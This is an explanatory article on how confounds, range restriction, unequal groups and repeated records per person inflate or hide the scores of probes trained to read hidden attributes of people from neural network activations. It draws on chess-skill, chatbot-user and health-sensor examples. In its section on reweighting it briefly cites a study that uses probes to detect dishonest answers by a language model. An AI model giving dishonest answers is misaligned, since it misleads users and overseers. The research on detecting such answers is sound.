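# Confounds in probing neural networks for hidden attributes of people

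## What a probe measures and how a confound enters

A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict a chosen property from a neural network's internal state. The method comes from language research. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, dates the first studies to 2015, when researchers predicted grammatical and semantic properties of words from a model's internal representations of them. Researchers have since used probes to predict properties of people, such as a chess player's skill or a chatbot user's age. These properties correlate with many other features of the data, so a probe can score well by detecting one of those features instead.

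### Activations and probes

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. An activation is the vector (the ordered list) of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one position, for example at one word of a text. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, a board position passes through 20 layers, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021). Training adjusted the network to predict moves and the outcomes of games. The numbers in the middle layers are a by-product of this training, and nobody chose what they stand for.

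To build a probe, a researcher collects inputs that carry a label for the property, runs each one through the network and stores the activation from one layer. The network stays frozen, so none of its own weights change. The researcher then fits a predictor from activation to label. A linear probe has the form

ŷ = g(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. For a numerical property such as a rating, g leaves the sum as it is. For classes it turns the sum into probabilities. A nonlinear probe puts a small neural network in place of the weighted sum. Fitting means finding the w and b with the smallest error on the training examples, and the score comes from examples that the researcher held back. For each numerical chess concept, McGrath and colleagues fitted probes on 100,000 positions and tested them on 30,000 others, layer by layer.

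Belinkov points out that a probe's score depends on the network, its training data, the type of probe and the dataset the researcher assembled for probing. Confounds enter mainly through the probing dataset.

### Why a network might infer who is behind the data

A latent attribute is a property of the person who produced the data that the input does not state. For example, a chess transcript lists the moves but not the players' skill. A network that predicts the next move would do better with an estimate of that skill, because weak and strong players play differently from the same position. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports evidence of such an estimate in a network trained on human games.

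The same argument applies to text. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) models each document as having a hidden context that changes the probabilities of the next word. The author's identity can be part of that context. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, showed how this could work with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both. One author writes each article, and the text never names the author's type. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 such articles. A linear probe on the model's state at the fifth token (the unit of text the model processes) then recovered the author's type in 98% of new articles, even though the model had never received a label for it.

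Real authors do not list random facts, and Andreas states that real models infer the author of a text far less cleanly. The experiment shows that next-word prediction alone can be enough to produce a readable trace of the author. Researchers still have to measure whether a given network holds such a trace for a given attribute.

### What the network can and cannot add

X is the input, such as a conversation or a list of moves, and H is the activation the network computes from it. Y is the latent attribute. C is a confound, a feature that correlates with Y in the dataset and lets a probe score well without detecting Y. If Y is a user's age, C might be the topic of the conversation.

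The network has no access to the person except through X, so any information H holds about Y came through X. Processing X cannot add information about Y, so H cannot hold more information about Y than X does. This is the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. In symbols, I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; X), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) credits Pimentel and colleagues (2020) with making this point for probes.

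By this measure, the raw transcript is always at least as informative as the network's state, so an ideal reader would not need the network. But probes are far from ideal readers. McGrath and colleagues compare the situation to an encrypted image, which contains everything the original does but is useless to someone looking at it. A network's layers can do the reverse, putting information into a form that a weighted sum can pick up. A high probe score therefore shows that H contains accessible information about Y, or about something that goes with Y.

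A low score is harder to interpret. McGrath and colleagues found that, for some chess concepts, the accuracy of their linear probes peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the later layers discarded the information or kept it in a form that a linear probe misses.

### Three claims that rest on the same score

Researchers use high probe scores to support claims of different strength. The weakest claim is that the attribute can be predicted from the input. This can be true without a language model. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) cites early work that inferred authors' age, gender and personality from blogs and social media posts, using only style and vocabulary features. The checks for this claim concern the data: whether the labels measure the attribute, whether the score accounts for unequal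 groups, and whether the probe still works on people and sources absent from its training set.

A stronger claim is that the network has computed more about the attribute than simple features of the input give. Testing this requires comparing the probe's score with a baseline. McGrath and colleagues trained the same probes directly on the input to AlphaZero and found that many concepts were easier to predict from the activations, though the number of pieces was already easy to predict from the board. For attributes of users, Garg found that counts of short word sequences predicted nearly as well as published probes did, and close enough to the best possible score to leave little room for improvement. Other checks compare the trained network with an untrained one, or use control tasks, which assign labels at random to detect a probe that merely memorises. The claim also needs a test that separates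 Y from any C the researcher can name.

The strongest claim is that the network uses the attribute to produce its output. No probe score can establish this. Belinkov describes a demonstration by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained networks on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recommends probes for finding out what information is present and suggesting hypotheses, and interventions for testing claims about use. In an intervention, researchers change the activation and check whether the output changes as expected.

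In the encyclopedia experiment, the 98% score is evidence that the attribute is predictable, but not that the network computed something difficult, because a trivial rule does equally well. Suppose that A and B are equally large and share no proposition, and that each token is one proposition. The rule outputs "A" if the first five propositions all come from A, "B" if they all come from B, and "both" otherwise. It fails only when an author who believes everything happens to draw all five from one set. This happens in 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16, of the articles by such authors, which make up a third of the total, so the error rate is 1 in 48 and the rule scores about 98%. Andreas had separate evidence that the network uses the information. When he set the model's initial state to the average state from articles by A-type authors, 89% of what it generated was A-type. This shows an effect on the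 output, but he replaced the whole state and so did not test the particular direction that the probe had found.

### The basic example of a confound

In an invented set of 1,000 chatbot users, 500 are older and 500 are younger. Of the older users, 400 write about politics and 100 about something else. Of the younger users, 100 write about politics and 400 about something else. If age is the attribute Y and topic is the confound C, then C agrees with Y for 80% of users. A probe that detects only the topic, and classifies users as "older" if they write about politics and "younger" otherwise, would therefore be 80% accurate without detecting age.

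If the same probe is tested on users whose topic is independent of their age, with half of each age group writing about politics, its accuracy falls to 50%, the level of guessing. If the relationship is reversed, so that topic matches age in only 20% of cases, its accuracy is 20%. The table compares this probe with two others that have the same starting score. One uses a genuine signal of age that is right in 80% of cases whatever the topic. The other uses the topic for a random half of the users and the genuine signal for the rest.

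| What the probe reads | C agrees with Y in 80% of cases | C and Y independent (50%) | Agreement reversed (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the confound | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Only a signal of the attribute | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Each for half of the users | 80% | 65% | 50% |

The three look the same in the left-hand column. Testing on new users from the same source does not help, because topic and age agree in 80% of their cases too. McGrath and colleagues note about their own probes that a held-out test set shows that a confound carries over to new examples, but cannot show that the probe reads the intended concept. It also matters that the probe stays fixed, because a probe retrained on the reversed data would learn the opposite rule, that politics means "younger", and score 80% again.

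A confound can also hide a real signal. Suppose the activations contain a signal of age that is right in 70% of cases, with errors unrelated to the topic. A probe trained on the original 1,000 users can use both cues, but when they conflict, its best guess is to follow the topic, which is right more often. Its answers therefore match the topic for every user, and it again scores 80%, 50% and 20% across the three settings. The drop to 50% shows what this probe learned from this dataset, but it doesn't show that the network holds nothing about age. A probe trained on users for whom topic and age are independent would score 70%.

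Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, ran experiments of this design on two language models. One experiment used short biographies of surgeons and nurses, with occupation as the target and gender as the confound. In the original collection, 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women. Klein trained 70 linear probes per model on samples where gender and occupation agreed in 90% of cases. For one of the models, 65 of the 70 probes were statistically tied with the best, which separated surgeons from nurses almost perfectly. Klein then had a language model swap only the pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in the test biographies. Depending on the probe, the swap moved the tied probes' occupation scores by 9% to 42% of the average distance between surgeons' and nurses' scores. The systematic shift mostly disappeared when gender and occupation were uncorrelated in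 the training samples.

A probe can score perfectly and still respond to a confound. Klein gives a short proof using AUROC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Let the attribute Y and the confound C each be 0 or 1, and let a probe output Y + αC, with 0 < α < 1. Every positive case scores at least 1 and every negative case scores at most α, so the AUROC is 1, yet the output changes whenever C does.

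### Why data from people are prone to this

Attributes of people are correlated. Age, for example, is correlated with employment and marital status, and all three affect what a person talks about. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations with chatbots and found that younger users discussed job searches more often, older users elections and parties, and women travel and cooking. A probe for age or gender can draw on any of these topics. Groups also differ in size, and in one of the study's two datasets, always predicting the largest ethnic group scored 73.2 out of 100. The other dataset has 26,521 English conversations from only 1,220 people, about 22 each, so a probe that learns to recognise a person's habits can reuse the label it saw with them. The labels are also only proxies for the attributes. Neplenbroek and colleagues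 used self-reported groups, and Karvonen used a rating computed from results to measure skill. A probe trained on such labels also learns to predict whatever else affects the self-report or the rating.

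## Choosing labels, groups and a score: the case of chess skill

Karvonen probed the same chess networks for player skill twice, with different groups of players. The first result was hard to interpret and the second looked strong. Since the networks had not changed, the case shows how much a probe's score depends on the choice of labels, groups and metric.

### The networks and the first probe

Karvonen trained two networks on 16 million games from Lichess, an online chess site. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the other has 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Each game was a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the networks were trained only to predict the next character. They never received the rules, the position on the board or the players' ratings. Still, more than 99% of their moves were legal, and the larger network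 scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, which plays at a rating of about 1300.

These ratings are on the Elo scale. A player's rating rises after wins and falls after losses, by an amount that depends on the opponent's rating. Under the standard formula, a player rated d points above the opponent should have an average score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½, so a 200-point lead gives 0.76. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes a family of chess networks, gives a range from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. For US Chess Federation ratings, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) gives 1200 as typical of an intermediate player and 2100 of a local champion, and says online ratings are significantly higher. Karvonen's *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World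 Representation*, the first write-up of the experiment, also says Lichess ratings appear to be high. A player rated 1550 on Lichess may therefore have a different rating elsewhere.

The rating also sums up many past results, while the network receives a single game. Strong players sometimes play badly, so even an expert who judged the game perfectly would estimate the rating with some error.

Karvonen used the rating of the player with the white pieces as the label. The activations, 512 numbers each, came from turns 25 to 35, because skill is hard to judge early in a game. A linear probe on the trained network estimated this rating with an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 for the same probe on a network with random weights. Karvonen found this comparison hard to interpret because most of the games had ratings between 1550 and 1900, and a 1700 player is hard to tell from a 1900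 player on any evidence.

### Range restriction

A sample has a restricted range when it covers only a narrow band of the attribute. Ratings from 1550 to 1900 span 350 points, about a seventh of the range that *Chessformer* gives. Restriction makes a probe look worse on some measures and better on others.

It looks worse on R², the usual score for numerical predictions:

R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of the squared errors from always guessing the mean)

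R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average for everyone. In a narrow sample, that guess is already close to each person's true value, so the probe has little error left to remove.

A probe tested on a narrow range of ratings looks better on average error in points, because the ratings vary less. Suppose that ratings in some population follow a normal curve with a mean of 1800 and a standard deviation of 250, and that the activations contain a signal with a correlation of 0.6 with the rating. In the whole population, a probe that uses this signal has an average error of 160 points, against 199 for always guessing 1800. Among only the players rated between 1625 and 1975, always guessing 1800 has an average error of 84 points, about half the probe's error in the whole population, even though the guess uses no information about the player.

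An average error therefore has to be compared with the error of a constant guess on the same sample. We can roughly estimate R² for Karvonen's first probe if we assume that the average error is the mean absolute error, that the errors are normally distributed, and that the untrained network did about as well as a constant guess. R² is then 1 − (150/215)², or about 0.51. On these assumptions, the first probe already accounted for about half of the variation in ratings, which is a substantial signal.

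Range restriction can also produce a false negative. Kubota, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *How good was my shot?*, trained a network on video of 53 professional table tennis players, with one vector per player summarising how they hit the ball. Linear probes on these vectors could tell men from women, left-handers from right-handers and taller players from shorter ones, but not players above the median age from those below it. Kubota and colleagues suggest that the sample was too narrow, since all the players competed at the same level in the same few years. The result is not evidence that age is unrelated to how people play table tennis.

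In the same experiment, players were easier to order when their ranks were further apart. A small network received the vectors of two players whose ranks it had not been given and predicted which one ranked higher. It was right for 77.3% of the pairs of men and 73.5% of the pairs of women. For players more than five ranks apart, the figures rose to 87.4% and 79.8%.

### Comparing extreme groups

Karvonen's solution was to exclude players rated between 1550 and 2050 and train a new probe to classify the rest as below or above that range. The table gives the probe's accuracy at the best layer of each network.

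| Network | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |

The gap between trained and untrained networks is now about 20 percentage points. The earlier write-up used cut-offs of 1516 and 2029 and found a similar gap, with 89% for trained networks and 66% for untrained ones, so the result doesn't depend on the exact boundaries.

But comparing extremes raises the score of any signal, including a weak one. The next table compares two signals in three samples from the invented population, which has a mean rating of 1800 and a standard deviation of 250. One signal correlates with the rating at 0.6, and the other, which could be a confound, at 0.3. Accuracy refers to classifying players as above or below 1800.

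| Players in the sample | Accuracy, correlation 0.6 | R², correlation 0.6 | Accuracy, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1625 to 1975 | 60% | 0.08 | 54% |
| Everyone | 70% | 0.36 | 60% |
| Below 1550 or above 2050 | 86% | 0.59 | 68% |

Every row uses the same signals and differs only in which players were chosen. That choice raises the stronger signal's accuracy from 60% to 86%. The weaker signal reaches 68% in the bottom row, which someone who did not know how the players were chosen might take for a modest success.

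If ratings are normally distributed around 1690, the average in Karvonen's training games, a signal with the R² of 0.51 estimated above would separate players below 1550 from players above 2050 with an accuracy of a little over 90%, which is in line with the 90.5% result. The two experiments are consistent with one signal of fixed strength. The second experiment made that signal visible, but it is not evidence that the networks hold more information about skill than the first suggested.

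Leaving out the middle also means that a probe could do very well on the extremes even if the network represents only gross blunders and nothing that distinguishes a 1700 player from a 1900 player. Gross blunders are common below 1550 and rare above 2050. A simple check is to run the finished probe on the omitted players, those rated between 1550 and 2050, and test whether its output rises steadily with rating. Another option is to sample equal numbers of players from every band of a wide rating range and fit a regression, which keeps the middle players without over-representing them.

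### What else separates weak players from strong ones

In the first write-up, Karvonen concedes that the model may be learning some feature that is mostly correlated with skill, but adds that 89% is a good result for such a difficult task. The concession is right, but a high score does not rule out a confound, since players 500 points apart differ in many ways besides skill.

The most serious candidate is the opponent's skill. Chess sites usually pair players of similar strength. If no two opponents differ by more than 200 rating points, every White player below 1550 faces someone below 1750, and every White player above 2050 faces someone above 1850. A probe that detected only Black's skill, with a cut-off at 1800, would then classify every White player in both groups correctly. The network also has to predict Black's moves, and estimating Black's skill would help it do so. Karvonen's scores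 are therefore compatible with a network that tracks White's skill, Black's skill or the general level of the game. This is an inference from how pairing works, and testing it would require games between players of very different ratings.

Other researchers treat the opponent's rating as informative. *Chessformer* gives its networks both players' ratings. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (Zhong, Huang and Greenberg, 2025) sorts Lichess games by the average of the two ratings, in effect assigning a skill level to each game rather than to each player.

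Zhong and colleagues also provide evidence about openings. They split games into seven bands, from below 1000 to above 2250, and trained a separate model of move sequences on each. The models were given no information about the board or the rules, and predicted each move from at most the four preceding moves. A new game was assigned to the band whose model gave its moves the highest probability. With 1,000 test games per band, guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. The method was right 31.7% of the time using the first 16 half-moves (8 by each side), but only 26.8% using 100 half-moves.

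The opening moves alone carry information about rating that can be extracted with simple counts. From 16 half-moves, the models identified 43.3% of the games in the top band and 37.2% in the bottom one, but only 23% to 25% in the two bands between 1400 and 1800. Part of this difference is an artefact, because an end band has only one neighbouring band to be confused with. Even so, comparing extreme groups favours a probe that detects openings. Karvonen's activations come from later in the game, but the network has the whole transcript as input and may retain information about the opening. The probe also classed nearly all games that started with random moves as low-skill.

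Three further candidates are inferences that none of these studies tests:

- Game length. The activations come from turns 25 to 35, so short games drop out. If weak players' games end early more often, those that remain are an unusual selection.
- Material. Stronger and weaker players may have different numbers of pieces left by turn 30. Karvonen's other probes recover the contents of nearly every square, so a linear probe for skill could use the piece count.
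- Time control. People make more mistakes in fast games, and the transcripts contain no clock times. If one rating group plays more fast games, the probe may detect haste.

Players show their skill through the quality of their moves. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) describes earlier systems that estimate a player's strength from how far the moves depart from the best ones, or predict Elo from features of the moves in a single game. A probe that relies on move quality is therefore using evidence of skill, but we would still need to check whether the network did any computation to obtain that evidence. A probe that relies on the opponent's rating, by contrast, would fail when a weak player met a strong one.

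Later chess studies have avoided some of these problems by design. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves and receives both players' ratings as input. They kept the board positions fixed, changed only the ratings, and probed for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under attack. Because the positions were identical at every rating, openings, opponents and game length could not differ between skill levels. Average probe accuracy stayed at about 96% from the lowest rating to the highest, although the moves became much better. The study addresses a different question from Karvonen's because Maia-2 is given the skill level and does not have to infer it. For another part of the study, Jiao and colleagues collected data from real games, balanced the games by skill level, and excluded the first ten half-moves and any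 moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. These exclusions would reduce two of the confounds above, openings and time pressure.

Baselines have also become stricter. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* probes a chess network for pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing its king. The probe scores well above three baselines: the raw board, an untrained network and random labels. Karvonen's skill probe had only an untrained network as a baseline.

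### When one group is larger

An unequal split between groups can give a useless probe high accuracy. If 900 of 1,000 players are weak and 100 are strong, a probe that always answers "weak" is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy averages the share correct in each group, here 100% and 0%, so this probe scores 50%.

Macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, also gives a low score to a probe that always guesses "weak". For one class, precision is the share of the probe's guesses of that class that are right, and recall is the share of the class's members that it labels correctly. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the weak players, precision is 0.9 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.95. For the strong players, F1 is 0 because the probe never guesses "strong". Macro F1 is therefore 0.47.

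In a real example, Karvonen's linear board probes classified each of the 64 squares as empty or as one of six types of piece in either colour, making 13 options. On the trained networks, they were right for 99.6% and 99.1% of squares. On the untrained ones, they were right for about 75%, which might suggest that a random network tracks most of the board.

Scoring each piece separately corrects that impression. On the untrained networks, F1 was about 0.82 for empty squares, but about 0.57 for queens and between 0.47 and 0.52 for knights and bishops. The average over the 13 options was about 0.60, compared with 0.99 for the trained networks. Empty squares make up half of the board at the start and more after every capture, so always answering "empty" is right at least half of the time. Each square also has its own probe, which can learn what usually stands there.

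The unit of scoring also matters. If errors were independent, probes with 99.6% accuracy per square would get all 64 squares of a position right only 77% of the time (0.996⁶⁴). At 99.1% per square, the figure would be 56%.

The skill scores in the earlier table are plain accuracies, so their meaning also depends on group sizes. The 69% and 70% from untrained networks show a real though modest signal if the two groups were equal, but if one group held 70% of the players, always guessing that group would have done as well. An unfiltered sample would probably be unequal, because the average rating of 1690 is much closer to 1550 than to 2050. Published results should give the group sizes beside the accuracy.

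### What each score hides

If a probe correctly flags 80% of strong players (its hit rate) and wrongly flags 20% of weak ones (its false-alarm rate), its precision, the share of flagged players who are strong, depends on how many of each are in the test set. With 500 players in each group, it flags 400 strong and 100 weak players, so its precision is 80%. With 100 strong and 900 weak players, the same probe flags 80 strong and 180 weak ones, and its precision falls to 80/260, or about 31%.

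The next table compares this probe with the constant guess and with a probe fitted directly to the unequal data. The last two columns use the same signal, and the AUROC figures assume that the probe's outputs are normally distributed with equal variance in both groups.

| Score | Always "weak", 90/10 split | Probe, 50/50 split | Same probe, 90/10 split | Same signal, fitted to the 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
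| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Precision for "strong" | none flagged | 80% | 31% | 69% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The constant guess has 90% accuracy, while a probe with a real signal has only 80%. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies when a language model should intervene in a conversation, reports AUROC first and balanced accuracy second because interventions are rare enough that the constant guess would have high accuracy.

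*PULSE* (2026), which makes yes-or-no predictions about cancer survivors from sensor data, uses balanced accuracy as its main score because that measure gives both groups equal weight. The last column shows a weakness of this score. A probe fitted to unequal data learns to predict "weak" unless the evidence is strong, so it finds only 32% of the strong players and its balanced accuracy drops to 65%. The drop comes from an unsuitable cut-off, but someone who looked at that figure alone might conclude that the activations contain little about skill.

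AUROC does not depend on the cut-off or on the size of the groups. For this reason, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used it in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* to compare probes on 113 yes-or-no datasets, some of them about people, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball. AUROC is a good measure of whether a signal exists, but it is less informative about whether the probe would be useful, because it averages over all cut-offs, including ones with an unacceptable number of false alarms. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) therefore omits AUROC and reports the hit rate at fixed false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%. The probe in the table has an AUROC of 0.88, but it finds only 26% of strong players when the cut-off is set to wrongly flag no more than 1% of weak ones.

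AUROC also becomes unreliable when one group is tiny. *Intention Collapse* (2026) estimates the uncertainty in its probes' scores by resampling the test data. In the most unequal cases, some resamples contained only one class, which leaves AUROC undefined. One probe scored 1.00 on its training data and 0.57 on the test data, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.79 for the test score. That range covers both chance and fairly good performance.

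Macro F1 is useful for revealing classes that a probe neglects, as with the chess pieces, but it changes with group sizes. The same probe scores 0.80 at a 50/50 split and 0.66 at 90/10, so values from studies with different proportions are not directly comparable. R² similarly changes with the spread of the attribute, as the table of rating bands showed. For a yes-or-no attribute, reporting AUROC with an interval, balanced accuracy and the group sizes together addresses most of these problems. For a numerical attribute, reports of R² need to include the standard deviation of the labels and the error of a constant guess.

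None of these scores can detect a confound. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets labels texts by whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. A single feature of the network separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The dataset's chatbot texts were more likely to end in a full stop and its human texts in a space.

### Equalising the groups

Researchers can also change the data instead of the score. Downsampling discards members of the larger group until both groups are the same size. For each of their 172 concepts, Jiao and colleagues collected up to 5,000 positions with the concept and 5,000 without it, then cut the larger set to the size of the smaller one. A plain accuracy of 96% is then easy to interpret, because guessing gives 50%.

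Downsampling the larger group discards data, which does the most harm when the other group is very small. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, measured this effect on two tasks, detecting spam emails and dishonest answers by a language model. They trained probes on a few positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives they had, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. The test set was always balanced. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was zero for spam and 0.007 for honesty. On these tasks, then, downsampling does almost no harm once the smaller group has a few dozen examples. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, though, and a less obvious attribute such as a user's age may need more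 examples.

Reweighting keeps all the data and counts errors on the smaller group more heavily. Each example is commonly given the weight n/(2k), where n is the total number of examples and k is the size of its group. With 900 weak and 100 strong players, the weights are 0.56 and 5, so each strong player counts nine times as much as each weak one. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that reweighting worked better than drawing the rare examples more often.

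Reweighting a linear probe, ŷ = g(w·h + b), mainly changes the constant b. If the probe's model of the data is right, reweighting a 90/10 split raises b by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, and leaves the weights w nearly unchanged. In the table above, this turns the probe in the last column into the one beside it. Balanced accuracy rises from 65% to 80% and plain accuracy falls from 92% to 80%, while AUROC stays at 0.88. A large gain in balanced accuracy after reweighting may therefore come only from moving the cut-off.

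Both methods also distort the probe's probabilities. If a reweighted probe gives a player a 50% chance of being strong, that figure applies to groups of equal size. In a population where one player in ten is strong, the same evidence implies a 10% chance. If the researcher equalises the test set too, precision will look far better than it would in use. For example, 80% precision on the equalised set would fall to 31% in that population.

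A more elaborate probe doesn't fix unequal groups either. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% in 19 steps, using the same share in the test data. They compared ordinary probes with probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. On average, the autoencoder probes did not outperform the ordinary ones at any ratio.

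Making the groups equal in size does not make them alike in other respects, so a confound has to be balanced separately. If a researcher discards low-rated White players at random until the two groups are the same size, those who remain still face low-rated opponents. *Why2Speak* had a similar problem. Its positive examples came from specially constructed scenarios and many of its negatives from ordinary dialogue, so a probe could succeed by telling the two sources apart. Within a single type of scenario, the probe's score before the model began to reason fell close to that of a text-only baseline.

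## Splitting the data by person and by source

Datasets about people often contain many records from each person. A record-wise split divides these records at random, so the same person usually appears in both the training and the test set. A probe can then identify the person and output the label attached to them in training, which is called identity confounding. A person-wise split prevents this by keeping all of a person's records in the same set.

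### How a probe can score 100% on random labels

Suppose 40 people contribute 50 conversations each, and a researcher randomly labels 20 of the people "A" and the other 20 "B", so there is no real attribute to find. If a record-wise split uses 80% of the data for training, the training set has about 40 conversations from each person and the test set about 10. If the activations reveal who wrote each conversation, the probe can learn each person's label and score close to 100% on the test set. Under a person-wise split, the probe is tested on people who weren't in the training set, and its accuracy averages 50%.

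This can happen even with a linear probe. Activations in Karvonen's chess networks have 512 numbers each, so a linear probe can split up to 513 of them into any two groups, barring special arrangements such as three points on a line. If each person's records lie close together, 40 people are like 40 points, and a linear probe can fit any labels assigned to them.

Some networks make people this easy to recognise. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Latent Space*, collected solutions to programming contests by 50 authors in each of three programming languages. They ran the solutions through 14 frozen networks and trained small nonlinear probes to identify the author. The best network in each language gave a macro F1 between 0.977 and 0.990, compared with about 0.02 for guessing. The lowest score was 0.417, so the risk varies a lot between networks.

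The number of people also determines how uncertain a score is. Suppose the researcher uses cross-validation, which divides the 40 people into groups (folds) and tests each fold with a probe trained on the others. If the probe gives the same answer for all of a person's records, it makes only 40 independent guesses. The standard error at 50% accuracy is then √(0.25/40), or about 8 percentage points. Treating the 2,000 records as independent would give about 1 point. A score of 58% could therefore easily be due to chance, since it is only about one standard error above 50%, but treating the records as independent would make it appear to be about seven standard errors above.

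### Evidence from health research

Much of the evidence on this problem comes from attempts to diagnose illness with phones and wearable sensors. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) used phone recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as sitting and walking. A classifier identified the activity from 2.56 seconds of sensor data. With a record-wise split, its error was about 2%, however many people were in the data. With a person-wise split, the error was 27% when the data came from two people, and fell to about 7% with all 30 people and 30 folds. Everyone did all six activities, so the classifier could not succeed by learning one label per person, but under the record-wise split it still benefited from training on how each person moved.

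Saeb and colleagues also simulated patients and healthy people, and tested the classifiers on ten further simulated people to find the true error. Splitting by person gave an estimate close to the true error, while splitting by record gave one that was far too low, especially with few people. Of the 62 published studies they reviewed, 28 had split by record. The median reported error was 5.6% in studies that split by record and 13.0% in those that split by person. These studies tackled different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

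In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), a debate about this work, Max Little objects that a gap between the two splits could have another cause. If people differ greatly, leaving some of them out of the training data may remove part of the pattern that connects the features to the label. The classifier then underfits, or misses that pattern, and the person-wise score is too pessimistic. The activity data partly support this, since adding people removed most of the person-wise error. A gap alone therefore doesn't show how much of the record-wise score comes from recognising people.

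### Shuffling labels by person

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, developed a way to separate the two explanations. Their first test has four steps:

1. Split the data by record.
2. Shuffle the labels among people, giving all of a person's records the same new label.
3. Train a classifier on the new labels and score it on the test records, also with the new labels.
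4. Repeat with many different shuffles.

The shuffled labels have no systematic connection to the disease, but each person still has the same label in the training and test sets. If the scores on the shuffled labels centre well above an AUROC of 0.5, the classifier is recognising people. If few shuffles score as high as the real labels, the classifier has also learned something correlated with the disease.

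The second test checks whether the recognition itself could be due to chance. It shuffles the feature vectors among all the records, which breaks their connection to both people and labels, and then repeats the first test. The medians from these runs centre on 0.5. If the original median is well above them, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the tests to voice recordings from 11 men with Parkinson's disease and 11 men of matching ages without it. Each man had made at least 100 recordings. With a record-wise split, the classifier's AUROC was 0.952 on the real labels, but the median on shuffled labels was 0.954, so the high score was no evidence that the classifier could detect the disease. On recordings of the men tapping on a phone, the classifier again recognised individual men, but only 1.4% of the shuffles matched its score on the real labels, so it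 had probably learned something about the disease as well.

This largely answers Little's objection, because underfitting cannot produce a score of 0.954 on meaningless labels. But there were also signs of underfitting in the tapping data, where the person-wise results became much clearer when the number of people rose from 22 to 290. Both effects can occur in the same dataset, and recruiting more people is the remedy for underfitting.

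In a later paper, *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019), the team found strong identity confounding in all three Parkinson's datasets it examined. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* reports a more direct check, in which classifiers trained on the children's movements with a record-wise split identified every participant correctly.

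To use the first test on a probe, a researcher shuffles the labels by person and refits the probe on the same frozen activations. Under a person-wise split, the shuffled scores centre on chance, and their spread shows how high a useless probe could score by luck with that many people. The test needs one label per person, so it suits age or native language but not mood, which changes between conversations. A small shift above 0.5 needs careful interpretation. In one simulation where people differed only by disease, the median shuffled score was still 0.55, because a shuffle rarely spreads the new labels evenly over patients and healthy people, and the classifier can exploit the imbalance.

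### What a person-wise split leaves in place

If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a classifier can detect age instead of illness, and it will work just as well on new people from the same study. Little gives this example, and Chaibub Neto and colleagues matched their participants by age for this reason.

Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, examined networks trained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. One of their datasets has 70 recordings from 17 people, labelled by self-reported stress. An earlier evaluation, with the same people in the training and test sets, reported a balanced accuracy of 0.90. When no one was in both sets, Lin and colleagues got between 0.43 and 0.50. The earlier figure was the best of four random splits, the worst of which gave 0.67, so choosing the best split probably also raised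 it.

They point out that even a high person-wise score would be ambiguous, because the network might have detected either a marker of stress or a stable trait that happened to correlate with stress in that sample. With only 17 people, many traits will correlate with the label by chance.

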